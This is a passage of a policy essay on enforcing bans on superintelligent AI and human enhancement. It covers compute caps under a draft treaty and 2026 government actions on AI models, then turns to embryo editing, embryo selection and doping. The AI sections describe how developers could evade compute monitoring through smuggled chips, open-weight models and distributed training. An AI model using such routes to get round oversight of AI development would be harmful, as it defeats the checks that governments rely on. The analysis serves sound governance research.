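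The review gives good reason to doubt that signing a treaty will change what a government does. It is weaker evidence about bans on technologies, because few treaties deal with them. An average can also hide a success like the Montreal Protocol, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties have not been studied rigorously enough to detect benefits. The result on enforcement is a correlation, and governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. But that result fits the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade in the banned chemicals with countries that have not joined.

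The finding about oversight seems to conflict with the common view that arms control treaties need it. Wan and colleagues examined 128 such treaties from 1817 to 2021, found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, and regard this as a serious weakness. Scharre and Lamberth also think that states will keep to a ban only if they can see whether their rivals do. The finding and this view are compatible if inspection helps only when someone will act on what the inspectors find. According to Scharre and Lamberth, fear that the enemy will respond in kind restrains armies in war, and a treaty's legal status seems to make little or no difference.

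### The conditions that recur

Four conditions recur where bans have held: users had a substitute, few suppliers could make the technology, others could detect violations, and violators had little to gain. The five bans met these conditions to very different degrees.

| Ban | Result | Substitute? | Few suppliers? | Detectable? | Low value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Lower use, near absence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once substitutes were available |
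| Nuclear weapons | Lower use | For states under an ally's protection | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Biological weapons | Lower use, with a vast secret violation | Yes, other weapons | No | Rarely | For most states |
| Landmines | Lower use, now weakening | Partly | No | Partly | Mainly in peacetime |
| Crossbows | Little or no delay | No equal one | No | Yes | No |

No single condition is essential. Nuclear weapons are extremely valuable, but few states can make the material for them without outsiders noticing. Germ weapons are easy to hide, but armies found them unreliable and hard to control. Easy detection is not enough by itself, since the medieval ban on crossbows failed even though their use was plainly visible. Five cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters, but low military value seems especially important. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important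 influence on whether states want to restrain a weapon.

They add that a ban has to draw a clear line. Bans on a whole type of weapon, such as poison gas or lasers designed to blind people permanently, have mostly held. Rules that allowed a weapon but restricted its use have held less well. Early twentieth-century rules expected submarines to get a merchant crew to safety before sinking their ship. This exposed the submarine to attack, and navies abandoned the rules in wartime. That history counts against Karchevskyi and colleagues' preference for allowing a technology and punishing misuse, at least in war, where no police force can punish anyone.

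A technology that does not yet exist is easier to ban in one way, because nobody depends on it, but legislators may describe the wrong thing. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore expect early bans to work better if they describe what a weapon is for and leave out technical details. The British bill on superintelligence partly follows this approach by defining the machine by the danger it poses.

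Superintelligence meets some of the conditions. Few companies can build the most advanced AI systems today, partly because these systems need so many specialised chips. Aguirre's Tool AI might be a substitute for many purposes. Heninger also argues, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop its spread, which favours acting early. But superintelligence clearly doesn't meet the condition of low value, since governments and companies expect enormous gains from it. Detection is also difficult, because a developer could change the software after inspectors leave. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, which seems less true of AI.

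*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) tries to measure how hard cooperation is. It grades five obstacles from 1 to 4, averages the grades and raises ten to the power of the average. Nuclear rivalry averages 3 and scores 1,000, while the most transformative AI averages 3.6 and scores 3,981. The ranking is plausible, but the scores add little to it, because the grades are the author's own judgements and the formula turns a net difference of three grade points in total into a fourfold gap.

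The larger problem is that a ban on superintelligence would need to be more effective than earlier bans. Korzekwa points out that the risk from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. But a single AI system might endanger everyone. In that case, a ban as effective as the one on nuclear weapons, with nine states outside it or exempt from it, could delay a catastrophe but would not be enough to prevent one.

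Some human enhancements would be easier to police than others. A brain implant needs a specialised manufacturer and a surgeon, and a scan can reveal it, whereas a pill may have many suppliers and leave no trace after a few days. Governments have less reason to race for enhancements than for weapons, but individuals may want them badly, as doping in sport suggests. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a plausible but uninvestigated case of people holding back from a technology despite incentives to pursue it. A ban on enhancement could also succeed by reducing use without ending it, because one illegal implant would normally harm only the person who received it.

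## Could a ban on superintelligent AI be enforced?

An AI model is a file that somebody can copy or hide within minutes, so inspectors have little hope of finding a forbidden one directly. They have a better chance of finding the hardware used to train it. Most plans for enforcing a ban on superintelligence therefore control computing power, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium rather than bomb designs.

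### From the chip factory to the training run

Developers train the strongest models on thousands of specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Governments with power over those few companies could record every chip as it leaves the factory and require owners to report any resale.

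The chips then go into data centres. Thousands of them in one building use as much electricity as a town and give off a lot of heat, so power records and satellite images can reveal an undeclared site. Inspectors can visit and count the chips, then compare the total with the sales records.

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, so inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing just by counting them. They need to see records of the work or fit the chips with tamper-resistant devices that report it. The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations the computers perform. A developer can estimate that number before starting, and an inspector can check it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.

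### A draft treaty

The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a much more detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid states to develop superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Like the British bill, it also restricts the steps that lead up to superintelligence, but mainly with limits that inspectors can measure.

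| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no need to report it |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The inspectors would allow only training methods on an approved list, and could pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Companies have already trained models with more compute than the upper limit would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

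Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would perform 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would take four years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with the largest legal unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models in secret, but could not train a forbidden one quickly.

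Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity data, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They would also restrict research that made AI more capable or made the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so investigators could interview them. States outside the treaty would get no advanced AI chips. A state that tried to build a superintelligence would face sanctions and then other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase that seems to allow force.

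The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a national ban, like those in the British and American bills, would delay development only briefly. However, the draft requires the two governments to approve special inspections by consensus, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites.

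### Ways around the limits

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a real test of chip controls, and smugglers have evaded them. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At the price above, that would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, enough to complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days.

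The same chips would take more than six years to complete a training run 500 times as large, about the scale of the biggest models of 2025. Smuggling on this scale could therefore easily break the treaty, but it could not soon produce a model that rivals the leading ones. A treaty would also be harder for smugglers to evade than the current controls, because the Chinese government would help look for the chips.

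No government can recall every copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public for anyone to download. DeepSeek-R1 is one example. Another is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft limits further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, but an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could reach that limit in about five months, and inspectors would have no routine way to detect it.

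A developer could also spread the work over many small sites. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that it had trained further, with much of the work done on computers supplied by contributors around the world. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, which makes this kind of training illegal but not much easier to detect. Four hidden clusters of 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If slow internet connections wasted nine-tenths of their computing power, the developer would need forty clusters, with chips worth about $20 million in total. A run 500 times as large would take 2,000 clusters even with no waste, and hiding those from two determined governments would be very difficult.

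Limits on training do not restrict how much computing power a finished model uses. Developers can get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on each problem, and Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that training compute may become less important. They also warn that once a model could do much of AI research by itself, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be far more intrusive. AI agents have improved since they wrote, making that warning more pressing. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work.

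### How much time falling costs leave

All of these loopholes grow as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose a capability costs *C* to train today and the cost falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*g*ᵗ, so a project with a budget of *B* can afford it after ln(*C*/*B*)/ln(*g*) years.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. This is separate from the price of running a finished model, which can be low even if training was expensive. If training costs $1 billion today (*C*) and a developer has a budget of $10 million (*B*), the developer could afford it in about 4.2 years at that rate, or in two years if the compute needed fell tenfold a year.

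For a ban, *B* is the largest project that inspectors would probably miss. If inspectors could find projects a tenth as large, down to $1 million, that would add only about two years to the original 4.2. Slowing research would help more, since cutting *g* from 3 to 1.5 would extend the 4.2 years to more than 11. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

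Without those restrictions, governments would have to keep tightening the limits. They would have to cut the 16-chip limit by two-thirds every year to keep unmonitored clusters from training increasingly capable systems, and after three years the limit would be less than one chip. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit would weaken in the same way. By January 2027, two years after DeepSeek-R1 came out, matching it should take a ninth of the original compute, or about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the treaty would allow a training run of that size with approval.

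The formula may be too pessimistic because it assumes that past progress continues. Much of that progress came from large companies running expensive experiments, and a ban would stop many of those even if it left theoretical research alone. The value of *C* for a superintelligence is also unknown and may be far more than $1 billion. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another advance of that size would shorten the 4.2 years by more than a year and a half.

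Controlling chips can therefore probably delay superintelligence for some years, but a delay of decades would depend on controlling research. Limits on research are much harder to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea with a notebook and a few chips.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

An American order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how much power a government already has over developers on its territory. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the requirement applied even to foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again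 from 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. The models returned on 1 July.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic as saying that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that other models on the market carried the same risks, and that the weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

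The legal basis was doubtful. Lawfare describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls export rules a strained fit, partly because the Trump administration had repealed the rule that would have covered model weights. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a recent executive order had explicitly ruled out compulsory approval of advanced models, and that the Commerce Department then imposed compulsory approval with less process than the voluntary scheme provided. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, likewise concludes that the government now has a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

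The episode shows that the state can make leading AI companies comply. One letter took two of the world's best models out of use within about a day, even though its legal authority was weak. A clear statute would strengthen the government's position, at least while only a few companies can build such systems.

But withdrawing a product is easier than preventing its development. Anthropic had already built Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it still had them on its computers while customers could not use them. The order also had no effect on Chinese developers, and it would not have stopped people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. It may even have helped foreign rivals. An industry source cited in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington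 could switch it off.

Governments could also misuse this power. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that the June order was retaliation, but if a law let officials stop any model at short notice, a court would need to review their reasons.

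### What the companies and governments asked for

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced AI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies released new models within about a week. A company can consistently want a limit on everyone while refusing to stop alone, though this may look hypocritical. Each chief executive also promised to slow down if his company recognised a threat, so each company would judge for itself whether there was one.

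Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman wanted international safety standards and fast reporting of incidents. These measures would make a ban easier to enforce later, but neither man is reported to have asked the Council for one.

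The United States refused even the milder forms of global control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Trump had said the day before that the country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and that it was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, by contrast, said the companies were right to warn that the world could not leave safety to them, and promised to seek a single set of global standards.

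China wants global governance of AI, but not the kind that a ban would need. In the speech, as reported by Xinhua, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, better regulation and emergency response, and human control of final military decisions. He also defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, encouraged open-source development and criticised exclusive groups of states. In November he warned against "erecting technological barriers", as quoted in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

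China's support for open models and its objection to technological barriers both conflict with the draft treaty. Open-weight models cannot be controlled once developers publish them, and denying chips to states outside a treaty is a technological barrier. China's objection to barriers may be negotiable, since it presumably objects mainly to American barriers against China, and the treaty would make it one of the two states in charge. Its support for open models may be harder to change, because they help Chinese companies win users abroad.

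The U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed on smaller steps. After a summit in September, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because the White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Berkowitz adds that nobody has said which incidents would count. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

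None of this limits what anyone may build, though it resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which governments build confidence and share information before they accept limits. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips are straining relations. The United States already controls chips, mainly to stay ahead of China, and this may make China less willing to trust a treaty that relies on chip controls.

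### Impossible to enforce, or unwanted?

People often confuse the objection that nobody could enforce a ban with the objection that powerful states do not want one. American opposition is good evidence only for the second, because Kratsios and Trump objected to slowing AI down rather than to the quality of the inspections.

A government might reject a ban because it doubts that its rival would comply or because it prefers to race, and these objections need different answers. Suppose a government values a halt by both sides at 10 and a race at 6, and would get nothing if it stopped while its rival carried on. It should then agree to stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above 60 per cent. Inspections can raise its confidence above that level, so better verification could produce a treaty. But if the government expects to win the race and values it at 12, it will refuse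 even if it is certain that its rival would comply. It would agree only if it changed its mind about the dangers or its chances of winning.

Trump's remarks about America's lead put his government in the second position. China's position is harder to judge. Xi called for safety coordination and human control of AI in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But a country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader, and China has not publicly offered to stop its own developers.

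Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk. That seems optimistic, because the American position did not change after the heads of two leading AI companies and Yoshua Bengio described the risk to the Security Council. A serious accident might be more persuasive than these warnings, provided that people could still recover from it.

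If both governments did want a ban, they could probably enforce it against the largest projects for several years, because the tens of thousands of chips these projects use are hard to hide. Enforcement would get harder the longer they waited, as more chips spread around the world and developers published stronger models. On the threefold trend, the size of the project that inspectors would have to find also shrinks by two-thirds with each year of delay.

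## Can limits on human enhancement be enforced?

Many human enhancements need little more than a clinic or a pill, so inspectors have less to look for than they do with AI, which needs chips and power lines. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2006), in *Regulating Human Biological Enhancements*, argued that effective limits are difficult to achieve because cultures disagree about which enhancements are wrong and political power is split among many sovereign states. A patient whose country forbids a treatment may be able to get it in another country.

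Greely does not want to leave the field to the market. When Stein (2025) asked him about companies planning to edit embryos, he said that in reproduction "the things you are breaking are babies". But he has opposed international bans, calling such regulation "neither progressive nor wise", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *All in the Genes*. The centre, which campaigns against heritable genome editing, replied that similar rules were already working well in over four dozen countries. Nobody could edit an embryo reliably at that time, so those rules had hardly been tested, though they have since had a better test.

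### Heritable genome editing

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, allows changes to a person's genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and never with the aim of changing the genome of descendants. It therefore forbids genetic enhancement of adults as well as all heritable editing. Germany and Britain never joined. German critics thought the treaty too permissive about research on people who cannot consent, while Britain objected to its ban on creating embryos for research. Yet both countries' own laws forbid pregnancies with edited embryos. By 2019, more than 40 countries had banned such pregnancies outright, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*. Governments have therefore largely agreed on this ban despite disagreeing about much of medical ethics, which counts against the first half of Greely's argument.

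The American limit is weaker and works indirectly. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA. Since fiscal 2016, Congress has used a clause in the agency's annual budget, called a rider, to forbid it to consider applications involving embryos with heritable changes. The version in the fiscal 2027 bill also provides that no such application may take effect, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. A company therefore cannot get the permission it needs, although no statute makes edited births a crime. The rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory research.

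A rider lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the rider, and the full Appropriations Committee restored it about two weeks later. The committee kept it for fiscal 2027, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug*.

The best-known violation happened in China. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed in 2019. China had guidelines against such work but no law that specifically made it a crime, so a court convicted him of illegal medical practice. It sentenced him to three years in prison (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). China has since made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

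A journalist, not a laboratory inspection, exposed He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment, and He then announced the births himself. A doctor who wanted neither fame nor customers might have escaped notice. The punishment did little to change He's mind, since Stein reported in 2025 that he was vowing to resume the work. It may have made others more cautious. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but he waited for official approval, and the health ministry called the idea premature. The three children from He's experiment are still the only publicly known people born from edited embryos.

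In May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". Several companies hope to move faster. Undark names three that reportedly hoped to edit embryos for pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that Origin was testing ways to repair disease genes and hoped to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

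Tie told the Guardian that "there is no way to stop this" (Kleeman, 2026). But her company, Origin, has said that it will work only in the United States and follow federal and state rules, so it cannot start a pregnancy unless the law changes or she finds a way round it.

Technical problems have also held companies back, so it is difficult to tell how much the law has restrained them. An editing tool may change some cells of an embryo and miss others, producing a mosaic. An embryologist can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result in those cells does not guarantee that the rest are sound. Newer tools reduce other errors. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) reports that Columbia University scientists described a method in June 2026 that changes DNA without introducing chromosomal abnormalities. If the remaining problems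 are solved, holding companies back will depend more on the bans.

Few patients have a strong medical reason to break the rules. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, covering 19 single-gene disorders, that fewer than a dozen US births a year would be to couples whose embryos would almost all be affected. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, concluded in a talk that heritable modification was only for enhancement, and said most of his audience wanted smarter babies. That market could be large, but nobody yet knows how to make a product that works, because intelligence depends on so many genes.

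Patent holders can also restrict human enhancement. The Broad Institute, where scientists developed the two most promising gene-editing methods, forbids its licensees from using them to make heritable changes in humans. A company that ignored this would risk a lawsuit as well as trouble with regulators. The restriction is useful because investors care about patents, but it ends when the patents expire, and a clinic could ignore it in a country where the institute has no patent.

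Human cloning is the most encouraging comparison, because nobody has produced a verified human clone in the three decades since Dolly the sheep, even though governments failed to agree on a worldwide treaty. The company Clonaid claimed a birth in 2002 but never offered proof. The treaty negotiations at the United Nations failed because some governments wanted to forbid cloning for research as well as for reproduction, which is the kind of disagreement Greely expected. In 2005, governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

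Human cloning also became more technically feasible, but no attempt is known to have succeeded. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep, after dozens of embryo transfers produced two healthy animals. A human project with similar odds would need many surrogate mothers and probably cause many miscarriages. It would offer most parents nothing that ordinary reproduction or IVF could not. The ban has therefore held under easy conditions, and its success is only weak evidence that a ban on safe edits for higher intelligence would hold.

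### Choosing embryos by genetic score

Parents can already try to have a more intelligent child without gene editing. During IVF, a laboratory can read the DNA of several embryos and score each one for a disease or trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Some companies say their tests let parents choose embryos for higher IQ, height or eye colour, according to AllSides' *Gene Edited Humans Are Official Reality*.

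The gains from embryo selection are likely to be modest. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo rather than one at random would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height on average. If a score explains 5 per cent of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is √0.05, or about 0.22. Scores vary less among siblings than among strangers, by a factor of roughly √½, or 0.71. The best of ten embryos will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and a standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The expected gain is then 15 × 0.22 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 3.6 points.

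With five embryos, the gain falls to about 2.7 points. If the score explained 15 per cent of the variation, ten embryos would give a gain of a little over 6 points. These figures assume that the best embryo leads to a birth, which often does not happen, and that scores predict differences between siblings as accurately as differences between strangers. Parents would rarely notice such a gain in one child.

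Rules on the genetic testing of embryos differ widely between countries. Germany allows it only where there is a high risk of stillbirth, miscarriage or serious hereditary disease, and an ethics commission must approve each case. British clinics need a licence and may test only for conditions that the regulator has approved, so they cannot score embryos for intelligence. The United States has no federal law limiting which traits parents may select. Professional bodies there have advised against using such scores in clinics, but companies still offer them.

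Patients can already get around the British rule. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some IVF patients in Britain were obtaining their embryos' raw genetic data from clinics, as data protection law allows, and sending it to an American company for scoring. The clinic may not use the result to choose an embryo, but if a patient asks for a particular one without giving a reason, the clinic may never know why. The rule is hard to enforce because it restricts information, which can cross a border far more easily than a patient or an embryo can.

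This supports Greely's view better than embryo editing does. A government could forbid clinics from releasing the data, but patients have good reasons to want their own medical records. It could also forbid patients from choosing between healthy embryos and leave the choice to the embryologist. That would be enforceable, but it would take away much of the personal control that opponents of such testing often want to protect.

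### Doping in sport

Sport has policed enhancement the longest and has the fullest data. Athletes agree to give urine and blood samples, sometimes without warning, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets common rules across countries. In 2023 laboratories analysed 288,865 samples and found banned substances in 0.80 per cent, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*.

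Athletes' own answers suggest that far more of them dope than tests catch. For *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Ulrich, Pope and colleagues questioned 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. They estimated that 43.6 per cent of those at the World Championships in Athletics and 57.1 per cent of those at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that only 0.5 and 3.6 per cent of official tests at these events, respectively, were positive.

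The two sets of figures are compatible, because tests can detect many drugs only for a short time. Suppose half of all athletes dope, and each has detectable traces on seven days a year. A test on a random day would be positive about 1 per cent of the time. The usual positive rate of 1 to 2 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how many athletes dope.

It is also weak evidence about deterrence. One of these athletes would have about a 2 per cent chance of failing a single random test, but about an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten. That could deter someone whose career depends on staying eligible. Athletes who know the testers' methods can lower the risk by changing their drugs or doses.

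#### How the survey worked

The survey let athletes admit doping without exposing themselves. Each athlete thought of somebody whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the question was whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the question was whether the athlete had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" answered.

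The researchers could still estimate *d*, the share of athletes who doped. About a third of athletes would get the harmless question, and half of those would answer yes, so the overall share of yes answers should be ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × *d*. If 46 per cent answered yes, *d* would be about 44 per cent.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reported much lower doping estimates, 21.2 per cent and 10.6 per cent, from a second survey at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so honest answers should average two plus the share of dopers. The actual average was below two. Petróczi and colleagues explained this by assuming that many athletes, nearly a third at the World Championships, had ignored the instructions and picked a low number. They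 also noted that most similar surveys of elite athletes had found doping rates between 0 and 25 per cent.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes might have lost count because they had to add up the true statements in their heads. On that assumption, the second survey implies that at least 36.7 and 39.9 per cent had doped. They also compared estimates of ordinary dietary supplement use at the Pan-Arab Games. The second survey's method gave 8.6 per cent and the first survey gave 70.1 per cent, while other research on elite athletes suggests about 70 per cent.

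That check makes the lowest estimates hard to believe. Careless answers could have distorted the first survey too, because athletes who chose yes or no at random would pull its estimate towards 50 per cent. But nearly 80 per cent of athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 21.2 per cent into 43.6, and random answers could not push the estimate for the Pan-Arab Games above 50. Ulrich and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, that at least 30 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 45 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped, seems the best available. Even the critics' figure for the World Championships is about 40 times the share of positive tests there.

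The ban may still have some effect, and the survey data are fifteen years old. The women's world records in shot put and discus date from 1987 and 1988, when steroid use was widespread and unannounced testing was rare. Later athletes have had better training and equipment but haven't come close to those records, which suggests that testing has at least reduced the doses athletes take. A more recent study, *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, found no more doping in sports that officials rate as high-risk than in others, possibly because testers watch the high-risk sports more closely. That study also relied on athletes' honesty.

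#### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026 a company held a competition in Las Vegas that allowed performance-enhancing drugs. Its founder had promised faster and stronger athletes than anyone had seen. The 42 competitors ran, swam and lifted weights in more than twenty events. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026), spectators saw on a screen that 90.5 per cent of the competitors had taken forms of testosterone and 78.6 per cent human growth hormone.

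Only one competitor at the Enhanced Games beat a world record, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, in a suit that ordinary competitions forbid. He had already swum a comparable time in a demonstration the year before, according to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026). Three athletes who said they were clean won their events. One of them, Fred Kerley, won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the Olympic final two years earlier, according to Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026).

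The results are weak evidence about what drugs can do, because the field was small, few of the athletes were at their peak, and nobody compared the same people with and without drugs over a full career. The results do suggest that simply allowing drugs will not quickly produce superhuman performances. If athletes come to believe that, fewer will think doping is worth risking a ban.

The Enhanced Games may still weaken the rules by offering athletes another way to earn a living. Winners received $250,000 each. Hunter Armstrong, another clean winner, said that eight national-team swimmers had asked him how to enter next time (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*). In 2025, World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, made people who take part in such events ineligible for its own. That rule deters swimmers as long as they value the Olympics more than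 the prize money. It has no effect on the general public, to whom the organisers sell supplements and testosterone creams.

### Treatment in another country

Travel is the plainest test of Greely's point about divided sovereignty, and the American rider has already failed once to prevent a treatment completed abroad. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy after a procedure that combined the mother's DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. The FDA later told him that it could not legally consider an application for such work and that he had to stop marketing it, which could restrict his business in the United States but not undo the treatment.

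Britain licenses mitochondrial donation. Parliament legalised it in 2015 for families at risk of serious disease, and the regulator approves each case. In 2025 the team in Newcastle reported eight births. Under this system, British patients could be treated legally at home, doctors risked losing their licence if they broke the rules, and researchers could monitor the children's health. Under a strict ban, the most determined families would have had to look for a clinic abroad.

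Some companies now openly consider working abroad. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own business rules, and Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to Undark. Próspera has already attracted customers for experimental treatments. The company Minicircle offered a gene therapy there for about $25,000. The therapy is supposed to increase muscle and slow ageing, but no large controlled trial has shown that it does.

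Permissive places can also change their rules. Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that zones like Próspera were unconstitutional, although Próspera kept operating and pursued a claim against the state for billions of dollars. Such uncertainty is probably a greater concern for a company planning years of embryo research and follow-up than for a patient who needs one injection.

Some American states now want to attract such patients themselves. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed centres sell experimental treatments that have completed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety in a small group. Patients do not have to be dying, as they do under the federal "right to try" law of 2018. Montana's doctors can therefore provide treatments that might put their licences at risk elsewhere.

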